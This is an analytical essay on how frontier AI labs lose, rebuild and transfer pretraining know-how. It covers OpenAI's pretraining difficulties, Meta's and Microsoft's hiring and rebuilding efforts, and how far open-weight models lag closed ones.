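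At the time, reasoning also improved models more than pretraining did for the same amount of compute. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, predicted in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that 2025 would be the year of reasoning. He later wrote that pretraining was waiting for reasoning to catch up to "log-linear returns", where each tenfold increase in compute brings the same improvement.

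An invented example shows why this favours the newer method. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reasoning, and a tenfold increase in either would improve the model equally. The increase takes 900 more units for pretraining but only 9 for reasoning, so the lab should choose reasoning even if it has the best pretraining team in the world. But after two tenfold increases, reasoning also uses 100 units, and the next increase takes as much compute as it would for pretraining. Transformer reported in 2025, roughly when Chen's effort was under way, that the amounts of compute used for the two were becoming comparable.

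This explanation fits GPT-5's modest pretraining very well. It also fits xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any other model at the time but was not clearly better than GPT-5. OpenAI was still short of chips in April 2026, when Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company would not have enough compute even for its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

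But a shortage of chips can explain only why OpenAI did fewer large runs, not why it needed Shallotpeat to fix bugs or why improvements that worked in small trials failed on a larger model. Meanwhile, Kourabi and Patel wrote that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains in 2025 by scaling up pretraining.

### New models, new bugs

A lab can have trouble when it tries something new even if it hasn't lost any skill. If that was OpenAI's problem, the faults should have appeared in larger models or new designs, experienced people should have run into them too, and the fixes should have helped with the next model.

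Much of this account fits the evidence. GPT-4.5's engineers had to track down an obscure bug in PyTorch, and they had rethought nearly every stage of the training stack for that run, according to Weights & Biases. Improvements that stop working as a model grows are a standard risk of a scaling ladder, even for teams that have been practising constantly. The reported transfer of fixes from Shallotpeat to Garlic looks like ordinary debugging. In June 2026 Chen gave Latent Space a similar account of the whole history of language models, in which people repeatedly declared that some bottleneck would end progress, and more careful engineering or a new idea got past it.

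GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and Garlic reportedly used much less data, so by those measures OpenAI was working at a scale it had already handled. Trouble at a familiar scale makes forgetting more plausible. But a new design can bring new bugs at any scale, and OpenAI was changing its methods. Brockman said that Spud brought together about two years of research. Nobody has published enough about Shallotpeat to show whether its bugs were new or old ones that an experienced team should have recognised.

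### Departures

If OpenAI got worse at pretraining because it lost the people who knew how to do it, its problems should have started after they left and eased when the company replaced them.

Some very senior people left OpenAI soon after it released GPT-4o in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, left that month, and McGrew left in September. But they led the whole research effort, and OpenAI still finished GPT-4.5 after they left. There is no public list of who held the company's detailed knowledge of pretraining, so outsiders can't tell whether the people who mattered most for large training runs left.

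Later departures explain OpenAI's pretraining trouble less well. Meta's recruiting drive in the summer of 2025 came after the trouble had started, if the estimate of 12 months is right. Chen told Core Memory that Meta had approached half of his direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and that all of them had said no. Jerry Tworek's exit was one of the most prominent, but he announced it only in January 2026, and he was known for his work on reasoning (Core Memory, *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger*, 2026).

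Chen's "superstar team" fits this explanation, because a company that has lost experts has to assemble new ones. It would fit equally well if OpenAI had moved good people from reasoning to pretraining. In that case the experts never left, and management could bring the skill back by reassigning them.

### Runs that nobody outside could see

Part of the gap may reflect which models companies choose to release. Companies release models that are good enough and cheap enough to sell, and have little reason to announce the rest. In the same interview, Chen said OpenAI already had unreleased models that performed as well as Gemini 3. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but it would be surprising if a lab that spends more compute on exploration than on its final models had no unreleased pretraining runs.

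If this is right, outsiders should disagree about which runs took place, as they do about GPT-4.1 and Garlic, and the apparent gap should shrink as more information comes out. Brockman's account does make it look smaller. He told Kantrowitz that he had spent most of his time over the previous 18 months on the company's chips and on supporting the teams that build its training software, so that they could scale up to big runs. That means the effort was under way by about October 2024, well before the half year that Chen described. The two years of research behind Spud go back further, to around the release of GPT-4o.

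Hidden runs can't explain everything, because people inside OpenAI also complained about its pretraining. But they make it risky to assume that the company got no practice between two released base models.

### How well forgetting fits

If OpenAI's engineers had forgotten how to pretrain, we would expect them to have failed at something they used to do well or repeated mistakes they had already learned to avoid. We would also expect these problems to have followed a long period without large runs, and to have been worse the longer that period lasted.

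The timing doesn't fit a loss of skill. The Information estimates that the trouble began around the end of 2024, when OpenAI was finishing GPT-4.5 or had just finished it. After its long preparation for that run, the team was as well practised as it had ever been.

Pretraining skill could have gone unused for long only between the end of the GPT-4.5 run and mid-2025, when Chen's effort began. That gap lasted at least three months, and perhaps six or more, since the run ended some time before the model's release. Even at the disputed retention rate that Benkard estimated for Lockheed, a team that did no pretraining for six months would keep 78% of its experience. The OpenAI staff's estimate that a handful of people could now retrain GPT-4 also suggests that they had not lost the skill.

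The recovery was also quick, and a team that had to relearn pretraining would probably have been slower. GPT-5.5 was released about 11 months after the start of Chen's half year, including the time for post-training. GPT-4.5 had taken about a year of preparation before its main run started. The loss figures that OpenAI has published from its test on internal code are more direct evidence of pretraining quality than GPT-5.5's benchmark scores, which also depend on later training. Cotra and Denain describe a recent acceleration in those loss figures.

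A milder form of neglect is much more believable. Google had put its effort into pretraining, and OpenAI into post-training. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google used less than 5% as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it, and that post-training was still relatively small for Gemini 3. Each company was strongest in the stage it had emphasised. That could be because practice builds skill, or simply because spending more on a stage gives better results.

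A lab that neglects pretraining can fall behind without losing any skill. OpenAI may have kept all the skill it had in 2024 while Google's pretraining improved. But neglect can be the cause only if OpenAI shifted to reasoning before its trouble with pretraining began. Chen's account supports that order, since he said that pretraining was working well when OpenAI made its bet on reasoning. The Decoder wrote instead that difficulties with pretraining had pushed OpenAI towards reasoning. Both may be partly right, if reasoning began as a small project and became the company's main priority only after larger pretraining runs disappointed.

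OpenAI could settle much of this question by publishing how Shallotpeat's loss compared with GPT-4o's at the same compute. A higher loss from a similar design would be evidence that OpenAI had lost skill, while an equal or lower loss would mean that it had kept its skill and Google had moved ahead.

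## Moving know-how by hiring people: Meta and Microsoft

If know-how is mostly in people's heads, a company that lacks it should be able to get it by hiring people who have it. Meta tried this on an extraordinary scale in 2025 after its Llama 4 models disappointed, and a year later released a model that came close to the best available. This is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of the idea, although Meta also changed much else that year.

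### What went wrong with Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Kahn (2026) writes in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Maverick was "widely panned as a dud". Meta later admitted that some of its published test scores came from unreleased versions tuned for particular tasks. It did not release Behemoth, the largest model in the family.

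A year earlier, Llama 3 had been the leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). Meta kept training models in between, so Llama 4 is not an example of skill fading through disuse.

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) of SemiAnalysis give the most detailed diagnosis of Behemoth's failure in *Meta Superintelligence*. They blame the model's attention method, routing and data, and poor coordination between researchers. They present this as their own belief and cite no sources for it.

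Attention is the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In a text of $n$ tokens there are about $n^2/2$ pairs to compare, which gets expensive for long texts. Meta chose chunked attention, which cuts the text into blocks of $c$ tokens and compares tokens only within a block:

$$\text{full: } \frac{n^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{chunked: } \frac{n}{c}\cdot\frac{c^2}{2} = \frac{nc}{2}$$

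For example, splitting a text of 64,000 tokens into blocks of 8,000 cuts the comparisons to an eighth. But the first token in each block can't draw on anything before it. Some of Behemoth's layers still covered the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think this was too little for a reasoning model, whose reasoning can span several blocks. They also believe Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have revealed the problem.

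The team also switched the routing partway through the run from expert choice, the rule that lets later words influence earlier ones, to token choice, which lets tokens choose their experts. This switch is fairly normal, because expert choice works badly when a model writes one token at a time. But the model lost so much in the switch that it ended up worse than if Meta had used token choice throughout. The rumour about Llama 4 in Dwarkesh Patel's notes is similar, but SemiAnalysis had published its version months earlier, so the rumour may not be independent evidence.

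During the run, Meta also switched from public collections of web pages to data from its own web crawler. A company's own crawler usually gives better data. But Meta had never tested its cleaning process at that scale, and the team struggled to remove junk and duplicates.

Patel and colleagues describe rival research directions behind these problems, with no leader who could choose between them. Meta made some design changes to the model without proper ablations. It did get some use out of Behemoth by training Scout and Maverick to imitate its word-by-word predictions, a technique called distillation, but a model trained this way is limited by the model it imitates.

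Very little of the missing knowledge in this account is tacit. Any good manual advises testing each change separately and testing a data pipeline before relying on it, and the team that had just trained Llama 3 must have known this. Meta seems to have lacked somebody with the authority to insist on it. A new leader could therefore have fixed a lot without bringing any secrets from a rival.

### The hiring campaign

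In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which had supplied training data to several of Meta's rivals. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer and head of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Patel and colleagues see the deal as a direct response to Llama 4's data problems. They expected Wang to bring many of Scale's best engineers, especially from a group specialising in testing models.

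Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly also tried to buy two start-ups founded by former OpenAI leaders, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. Either deal would have given Meta a ready-made team, but both companies refused. Meta did hire Daniel Gross, who had been running Safe Superintelligence, and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs one at a time.

SemiAnalysis reported that the typical offer was $200 million over four years, about 100 times what the researchers' peers earned. Some senior people at OpenAI turned down offers of a billion dollars. These reports are second-hand, and much of the money would have been in shares.

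Such pay is consistent with each researcher making only a small difference, because Meta was spending so much on AI. It was betting more than $100 billion, according to Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, and its finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". A $200 million hire pays off by making the rest of that spending just 0.2% more productive. The offers also forced rivals to pay their own staff more, which may have been part of Meta's reason for making them.

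### Muse Spark

On April 8, 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the new unit's first model. Over the previous nine months, the company had rebuilt its pretraining stack, changing the model architecture, optimiser and data selection, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026). The rebuilding therefore began in about July 2025, as the new recruits were arriving.

Meta says the new methods reach the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. To measure this, the team trained a series of small models with the new methods and fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates performance to compute. Such curves often have the form

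$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the training compute, and $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the team estimates from the small models. It can then find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches a chosen level of performance, and compare that with what the old methods needed:

$$\text{saving} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

If Maverick had needed 100 units of compute and the new curve reached the same level at 9, the saving would be about elevenfold.

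This is a sensible method, and any lab with a scaling ladder would use something like it. Its main weakness here is the comparison with Maverick, because a tenfold improvement on a poor model may only bring a lab to where its competitors already were. Meta also used Behemoth to train Maverick, and it does not say whether its figure includes Behemoth's compute. If it does, the real improvement in method is smaller. Meta adds that the new methods are much more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison", which partly answers the objection. But outsiders can't inspect the base models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the comparison probably left out Meta's strongest rivals.

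Independent tests, which are especially useful given Meta's history with Llama 4's test scores, also showed a big improvement. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had early access to the model and gave it 52 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher, according to the company's *Muse Spark* (2026). Maverick had scored 18 and Scout 13.

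The 34-point gap between Maverick and Muse Spark overstates Meta's improvement in pretraining, because Muse Spark reasons before answering, unlike the Llama 4 models. Much of the gap may come from adding reinforcement learning, which other labs had been doing since 2024.

Muse Spark was weaker at long practical tasks. On a test of realistic office work, it scored 1,427, against 1,676 for GPT-5.4 and 1,648 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that Alexandr Wang acknowledged "rough edges" and said bigger models were already in development.

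Meta then improved the model quickly. The table combines the April scores with those in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

| Model | Released | Score as of April 2026 | Score as of August 2026 | Score as of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 18 | – | – |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 52 | 43 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | – | 51 | 53 |
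| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | – | 54 | 57 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | – | – | 61 |

The original Muse Spark's score fell from 52 to 43 although the model hadn't changed, so the scale must have changed, and only scores in the same column are comparable. A stronger setting of version 1.3, available only to some of Meta's partners, scored 62, behind only two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. In October Meta released another set of models built to run agents (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*).

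Four releases in five months, each better than the last, make it unlikely that the first was a fluke. But version 1.3 improved mainly on practical tasks and science, where a lab can often make gains through post-training. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta has not disclosed Muse Spark's size, architecture or training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from better pretraining.

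### Other explanations for Meta's recovery

Meta had more compute for research after the reorganisation. SemiAnalysis described the company as going from very few chips per researcher to a great many. Until then, most of its capital spending had gone to social media and advertising, its main business. In 2025 it was building a one-gigawatt training cluster in Ohio and put up some data centres in tent-like structures to save time. Muse Spark is "small and fast by design", so a gigantic final run can't explain its quality. But the extra chips would still have let the team run the trials that Behemoth never had.

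Meta could also have learned a lot by reading. Between the two releases, other labs published more about how they trained reasoning models, so a team starting from scratch in July 2025 could copy what had worked, even without recruits from rivals.

The weak starting point matters most, because a lab that has skipped basic tests can make rapid progress by running them. The Llama 3 team had already shown that Meta could train a strong model, so some of the recovery may just be Meta returning to its earlier standard. The staff who stayed had also learned firsthand from Behemoth's failure. Nobody outside Meta knows how much of the new stack was their work.

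Still, Meta already had experienced engineers and access to published research when it trained Llama 4, and these were not enough. The new people probably helped, most plausibly by setting up proper tests and settling arguments over design. The public evidence doesn't show how much they helped, or whether Meta had to pay so much for their help.

We may learn more from departures. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch, one of the best-known recruits, was leaving in September 2026, having delayed his departure until Muse launched. If Meta's models keep pace after people like Tulloch leave, the know-how has probably spread to colleagues or into the code. If the models fall behind, the know-how may have left with the people Meta hired, though a rival's new idea could also put Meta behind.

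### Microsoft and the cap on model size

Microsoft began hiring earlier than Meta and under an unusual restriction. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman and several key researchers from Inflection, the AI start-up he had founded. One of them, Karén Simonyan, is now chief scientist of Microsoft's superintelligence team. Microsoft later added researchers from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

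For its first year and a half, the group could not train the largest models. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred the company from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) by itself and limited how much compute it could use to train a model, according to *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). AGI usually means a system that can do most mental work as well as a person.

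The evidence for the cap is good. Suleyman, who ran the work, told Goldman and Kahn on the record that the cap was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. Under the terms OpenAI published in October 2025, Microsoft can "now independently pursue AGI", which implies that it previously could not. A cap still applies if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI, but it is far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Goldman and Kahn do not give the size of the old cap.

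So Microsoft had a team of experienced people whom a contract kept from training models at frontier scale. This was much milder than a ban on training, because the agreement limited the size of models but not their number. Suleyman said that by November 2025 Microsoft had been working to become self-sufficient in AI for about a year. The cap was in force for most of that year, but the team could still build its data pipelines, software and tests on smaller models. It would have missed only the practice that comes from very large runs.

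MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, followed in June 2026, about seven months after the new terms. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Targets Legal Fears to Sell Its Powerful New AI Model* says this was less than a year after Microsoft unveiled its first in-house models. Those must be the first models from Suleyman's group, because the company comparison by Mertens and colleagues already included Microsoft models, and its data end in March 2025.

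MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model that has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* reports that the model matches Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult coding benchmark. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, raters preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Microsoft ran or commissioned these tests itself, and both Claude models had been out for months.

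MAI-Thinking-1 took 27 months, counting from the arrival of Inflection's staff, and the team was free to train bigger models only for the last seven. Microsoft calls the model medium-sized, and without knowing the old cap we can't say whether the agreement would have prevented it. Suleyman expected Microsoft to need several years to get fully on the path to the frontier.

Microsoft may also have learned from OpenAI without hiring anyone. Willison quotes the October 2025 terms, which give Microsoft rights to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. Those rights last through 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. Microsoft also kept rights to the models' architecture and parameters.

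In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) writes that the lab built every component itself and did not distil other companies' models. That can be true even if OpenAI's experience helped, because a team that has seen which methods worked at OpenAI can write all of its own code and still avoid many dead ends. The young physicists at Livermore benefited in a similar way from knowing that an atomic bomb was possible.

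### Compute or organisation?

When Suleyman launched the model, he told developers that "Intelligence is now a function of compute", according to the transcript in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026). On the same day he wrote that Microsoft's goal was an organisation that can "continuously improve, cycle after cycle". Microsoft would have little reason to build such an organisation if compute were all that mattered.

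The two statements are compatible if compute and method both matter. Suleyman described progress as "log linear", which can be written as follows, with $P$ for performance:

$$P = a + b\log_{10} C$$

A lab can raise $P$ by buying more compute, $C$, or by improving its methods, which raises $a$ or $b$. If $b$ is 5 points, a lab gains 5 points either by multiplying its compute by ten or by learning to get the same results from a tenth of the compute. On this view, the saving Meta claims for Muse Spark is worth as much as ten times the chips. A company with plenty of money can choose whichever is cheaper, and if every lab has similar chips, the lab with the best methods leads.

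Microsoft wants to keep this ability in its procedures as well as its people. Suleyman describes small teams that work towards short-term goals where failure would be clear, and that follow the rule "we ablate, we measure, we document" in everything they do. SemiAnalysis describes the Llama 4 project in almost the opposite way.

These descriptions come from a product launch, and a single reasoning model can't show that an organisation improves from one cycle to the next. Meta's series of Muse releases is better evidence of such improvement, though Meta talks about it less.

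### What job records show

In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) tried to measure how much companies gain on average by hiring AI workers, which a few famous cases can't show. (The lead author is Gavin Wang of the University of Texas at Dallas, not Meta's Alexandr Wang.) They searched the job titles and descriptions in 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 for terms such as "machine learning", found about 1.2 million AI workers, and traced their moves to 3,502 companies listed on American stock exchanges.

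For each company they calculated an "AI pool", the average share of AI workers at the firms it had hired from over the past five years:

$$\text{AI pool} = \sum_i p_i \times \frac{\text{AI workers at firm } i}{\text{all workers at firm } i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the company's AI recruits who came from firm $i$. If three-quarters of them came from a firm where 2% of staff worked on AI, and the rest from one where 0.4% did, the pool would be 1.6%. The researchers then asked whether companies with a larger pool had higher sales than others with the same capital, materials and staff.

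Sales were only slightly higher when the pool was larger. The coefficient was 0.005, so doubling the pool went with about 0.35% more sales. It fell to 0.002, or about 0.14% more sales, once the researchers accounted for the hiring of other IT workers. Wang and colleagues argue that the effect is still large for so few people, because AI workers were only about 0.2% of all staff, a tenth of the share that earlier studies found for IT workers.

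Better companies may simply attract recruits from better places. To check for this, the researchers used differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements, which stop people from joining a competitor. These laws affect who can change jobs but should not directly affect a distant company's sales. The effect stayed positive, with a coefficient of 0.007. That is reassuring, but the main comparison is still between different companies in the same industry, not between one company's results before and after it hired.

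The study's most striking finding, that the benefit comes mainly from recruits whose old employers had flat hierarchies, is less reliable. The paper defines flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of management levels, which should be in the hundreds or thousands for any large company. But in the published data the measure never goes above 12, the number of job levels the researchers used. They may have measured the number of levels instead. If so, a higher value would mean a taller hierarchy, and the benefit would come mainly from recruits whose old employers had tall hierarchies.

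Even the main result applies poorly to frontier labs, because most of these workers built things like recommendation systems or fraud detectors, and sales are a crude measure of what they knew. A few hires could have made a huge difference even if the average effect was tiny. The study does support the modest claim that AI workers bring something useful when they change jobs. But it counts individual moves, so it can't show whether workers bring more when their colleagues move with them.

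### Individuals or whole teams?

If much of a team's skill lies in its members' working relationships, a group that moves together should do better than the same number of strangers.

Anthropic is the best-known example of a group that moved together. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) maps the moves of about 60 leading figures among some 40 organisations, and describes how a group of senior staff left OpenAI around the end of 2020 to found the company. They included Tom Brown, lead author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship model of that year, and Jared Kaplan, who had started OpenAI's research on scaling laws, which became the basis of Anthropic's strategy. Mistral, a French lab, began in a similar way in 2023. Two of its three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, came from Meta, and the third, Arthur Mensch, came from Google DeepMind.

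Both companies became serious competitors, but this is weak evidence for the value of moving as a team. Investors give famous groups more money, and groups that fail are soon forgotten. After the teams left, OpenAI still trained GPT-4 and Meta still trained Llama 3. People who leave take their knowledge with them, but the old employer usually still has others who know the same things. Hiring therefore spreads know-how to more companies, and it does lasting harm to the old employer only if too few people there shared that knowledge.

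Thinking Machines shows that an expert team may not be enough. Its founders included several of the people responsible for GPT-4o's post-training, among them Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. All three returned to OpenAI in January 2026, about 15 months after the start-up's founding. Fletcher and Khan suggest that OpenAI's greater resources may have drawn them back. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that by August Metz had moved again, to Meta.

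Other labs have reached the frontier without an established team. Fletcher and Khan say xAI's founders shared no coherent research programme, yet in September 2026 xAI's Grok 4.6 tied with Muse Spark 1.3 on the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek, by most reports, recruited mainly young researchers in China and trained them itself, so hiring from a leading lab doesn't seem essential either. That fits Hugging Face's view that DeepSeek became good through frequent practice.

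Meta hired people from several rivals, many of whom had never worked together, and had a strong model nine months after it began rebuilding. Microsoft started with a core group from one company and took much longer. We would expect the opposite if keeping teams intact mattered most, but Microsoft was also subject to the cap and may have felt less urgency while it could use OpenAI's models.

How many people a lab needs to hire probably depends on the kind of know-how it lacks. One experienced recruit could have told Meta that it needed tests for long texts, or recognised early that the routing switch was going badly. But one person can't clean a new crawler's data or decide between rival designs without support from management. A lab that already has chips, engineers and working code may therefore need only a few outsiders who have seen a large run succeed, while a start-up has to bring in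 nearly a whole team.

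## Moving know-how by documents, code and AI agents

A lab has little need to hire a rival's experts if files can hold most of what they know. The best evidence that files can is an estimate by OpenAI staff, in their 2025 talk on GPT-4.5, that five to ten people could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch.

GPT-4.5, by contrast, took "hundreds of people" and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to Deciphr AI's notes on the talk. Repeating an old model therefore took far less effort than making a new one, even at the same company in the same year.

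### Why repeating a run is cheap

Much of the work on a new model goes into decisions that a team repeating it can skip. For six to nine months before the GPT-4.5 run, the model's designers worked closely with the designers of the computer systems, because each group's choices limited the other's. A team repeating GPT-4 would already have a design that worked, and wouldn't need a scaling ladder to test it.

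Newer chips also make an old run easier to repeat. About 8,300 H100s could do the work of GPT-4's 25,000 A100s in the same time. With eight chips per machine, that is about 1,040 machines instead of 3,125. If each machine failed as often as those in Meta's Llama 3 run, the original job would have stopped about 12 times a day and the repeat would stop about 4 times. OpenAI's training stack has improved too. The company learned to run one job across several clusters for GPT-4.5, so a job that fits in one cluster should now be fairly routine. The code also contains the fixes for old bugs, even if no one remembers finding them.

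Knowing that something can be done helps a great deal. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI began developing its ideas about reasoning models in earnest in 2021. It released the first one in September 2024, and Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had their own within months. These labs did not have OpenAI's code, but they could see that the method worked and roughly what it did. Some of them had probably started before OpenAI's release, and people had moved between the labs. McGrew recalled two colleagues who worked together on getting a model to use a computer. One left for Anthropic, and both companies later released such a system.

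The five to ten people in the estimate would come from an OpenAI staff that had just finished a much larger model, and they could use the company's data, chips and support engineers. Such people need written instructions least. So the estimate is good evidence that a few experts with good tools can replace a large team, but weak evidence that the tools would work without the experts. A better test, which nobody has published, would be to give the code and notes to ten good engineers from outside the field and see how far they got.

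The estimate is also about a model that OpenAI released in 2023, and existing files don't contain the answers to some problems that a larger run would raise. The speakers said that they nearly always start a new run with problems still unsolved, and that another tenfold increase in scale would force them to deal with some that they had so far been able to put off.

### What public recipes leave out

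Outsiders can't read OpenAI's files, but they can read many that other developers publish. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, separates open-weight models from open-source ones, which also come with the training data and code. He puts DeepSeek, Kimi and Meta's Llama in the first group. The second includes Ai2's OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the models from Marin, a project that does its training in public. Nvidia's Nemotron is in between because Nvidia releases much of its data but not all.

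Hugging Face's handbook on SmolLM3 is the most useful of these for learning how a team makes decisions. It covers the trials that failed and the false leads as well as the final settings, and it tells the story of each major fault from the first odd curve to the fix. What it can't offer is experience of a large run. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in a training run at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

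where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. With 3 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 took about $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations. That is 500 times fewer than the $10^{26}$ that Kaplan gave as an upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Some faults appear only at larger scale, so even a reader who had absorbed the whole handbook would meet them unprepared.

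Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, described a much bigger run in its 2025 technical report, *Kimi K2*. The model uses 32 billion parameters per token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The most valuable part of the report is probably its account of Muon, an optimiser that became known through a public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible. In Moonshot's larger trials, Muon let some attention scores grow out of control. The team added a rule that shrinks the weights responsible whenever a score passes a limit, and the full run finished without any spikes in the loss. Others can copy this rule, but they can't repeat the run because Moonshot did not release its training data.

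The Argonne team's public talk is closer to a logbook. Foreman describes the failed runs as openly as the successful ones, which companies rarely do. But the talk doesn't give a proven fix for the collapse of the 80-billion-parameter model. Muon also diverged in one of the team's longer runs, so an optimiser that had worked for Moonshot on a far larger model still needed more work on a different machine with a different design.

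Open releases most often leave out data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, and none included the full data recipe that the definition requires. Some releases outside that group do include data. For example, a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

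The strongest models are not the best documented. Neither of the open-weight leaders at the end of 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, is on Lambert's list of fully open projects. The leading labs may also already know what researchers publish. McGrew said he would read academic papers and think, "they rediscovered this thing that we found a long time ago". He thought that by 2025, people outside a frontier lab were probably no longer seeing the newest ideas about reasoning. Public documents may therefore take a newcomer a long way, close to where the leaders were a year or two ago, without showing what the leaders are doing now.

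### How far behind the followers are

Labs outside the leading group are months behind, whereas we would expect them to be years behind if know-how were hard to move. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open-weight model's score on a general capability index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched it.

| Model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
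|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag grows by a day for every day that no better open-weight model appears. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368.

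The gap is not clearly shrinking, since Meta was almost as close behind in 2024 as Moonshot was in 2026. In June 2026, Dborin (*Prediction*, 2026) drew a line through the lags on a similar index that reached zero on December 3. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin had not taken the forecast too seriously. When he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed at just under five months throughout, and a large part of the apparent catching up came from coding.

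Mozilla gets a similar figure, 4.4 months, from data on how long a task a model can handle. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks longer by a factor of

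$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

When the best open-weight model can manage ten-hour tasks, the best closed model can manage tasks of about 17 hours. Mozilla also finds that open-weight models are improving faster, with the length of the tasks they can manage doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months, but Dborin's line is a good reason not to count on that.

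Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that each benchmark reflects what people were trying to do when it was created, so one fixed set of tests can't fairly measure the gap between open and closed models over several years. They think nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite its scores. But they consider two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, good enough for much of the coding work that made Anthropic rich.

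All these lags are measured from public release, and Raschka notes that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the lag in know-how is longer than three months by however long the labs kept those models private.

More importantly, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have been training large models constantly for years. A short lag shows that know-how does not stay inside one company for long, but we can't tell from it how much the followers learned from documents and how much they worked out themselves. The evidence that documents can pass on know-how would be far stronger if a team that had never trained a large model came within three months of the frontier by reading, but none of the models in the table came from such a team.

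### Copying from a stronger model

Part of the short lag may come from copying. A lab can send a rival's model many questions, collect the answers, and train its own model to give similar ones. This takes little more than an account and the money to pay for the queries. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of doing this to Claude on a large scale.

*The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2026) explains why this works so well. A trained model contains what the essay calls tacit machine knowledge, which is as hard to put into words as a craftsman's skill. But a craftsman has to teach apprentices one at a time, while engineers can copy a model, or train another to imitate it, without anyone having to understand the knowledge it contains. Chatterji is OpenAI's chief economist, though the essay is not OpenAI's work.

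Copying passes on the results of a training run, but not the skill of doing one. A lab that trains on Claude's answers to programming questions may get a model that programs better. But the lab doesn't learn which of Anthropic's trials failed, how Anthropic cleaned its data, or what its engineers do when the loss jumps. If Anthropic blocks the lab's account or stops releasing models, the lab has to make the next improvement itself.

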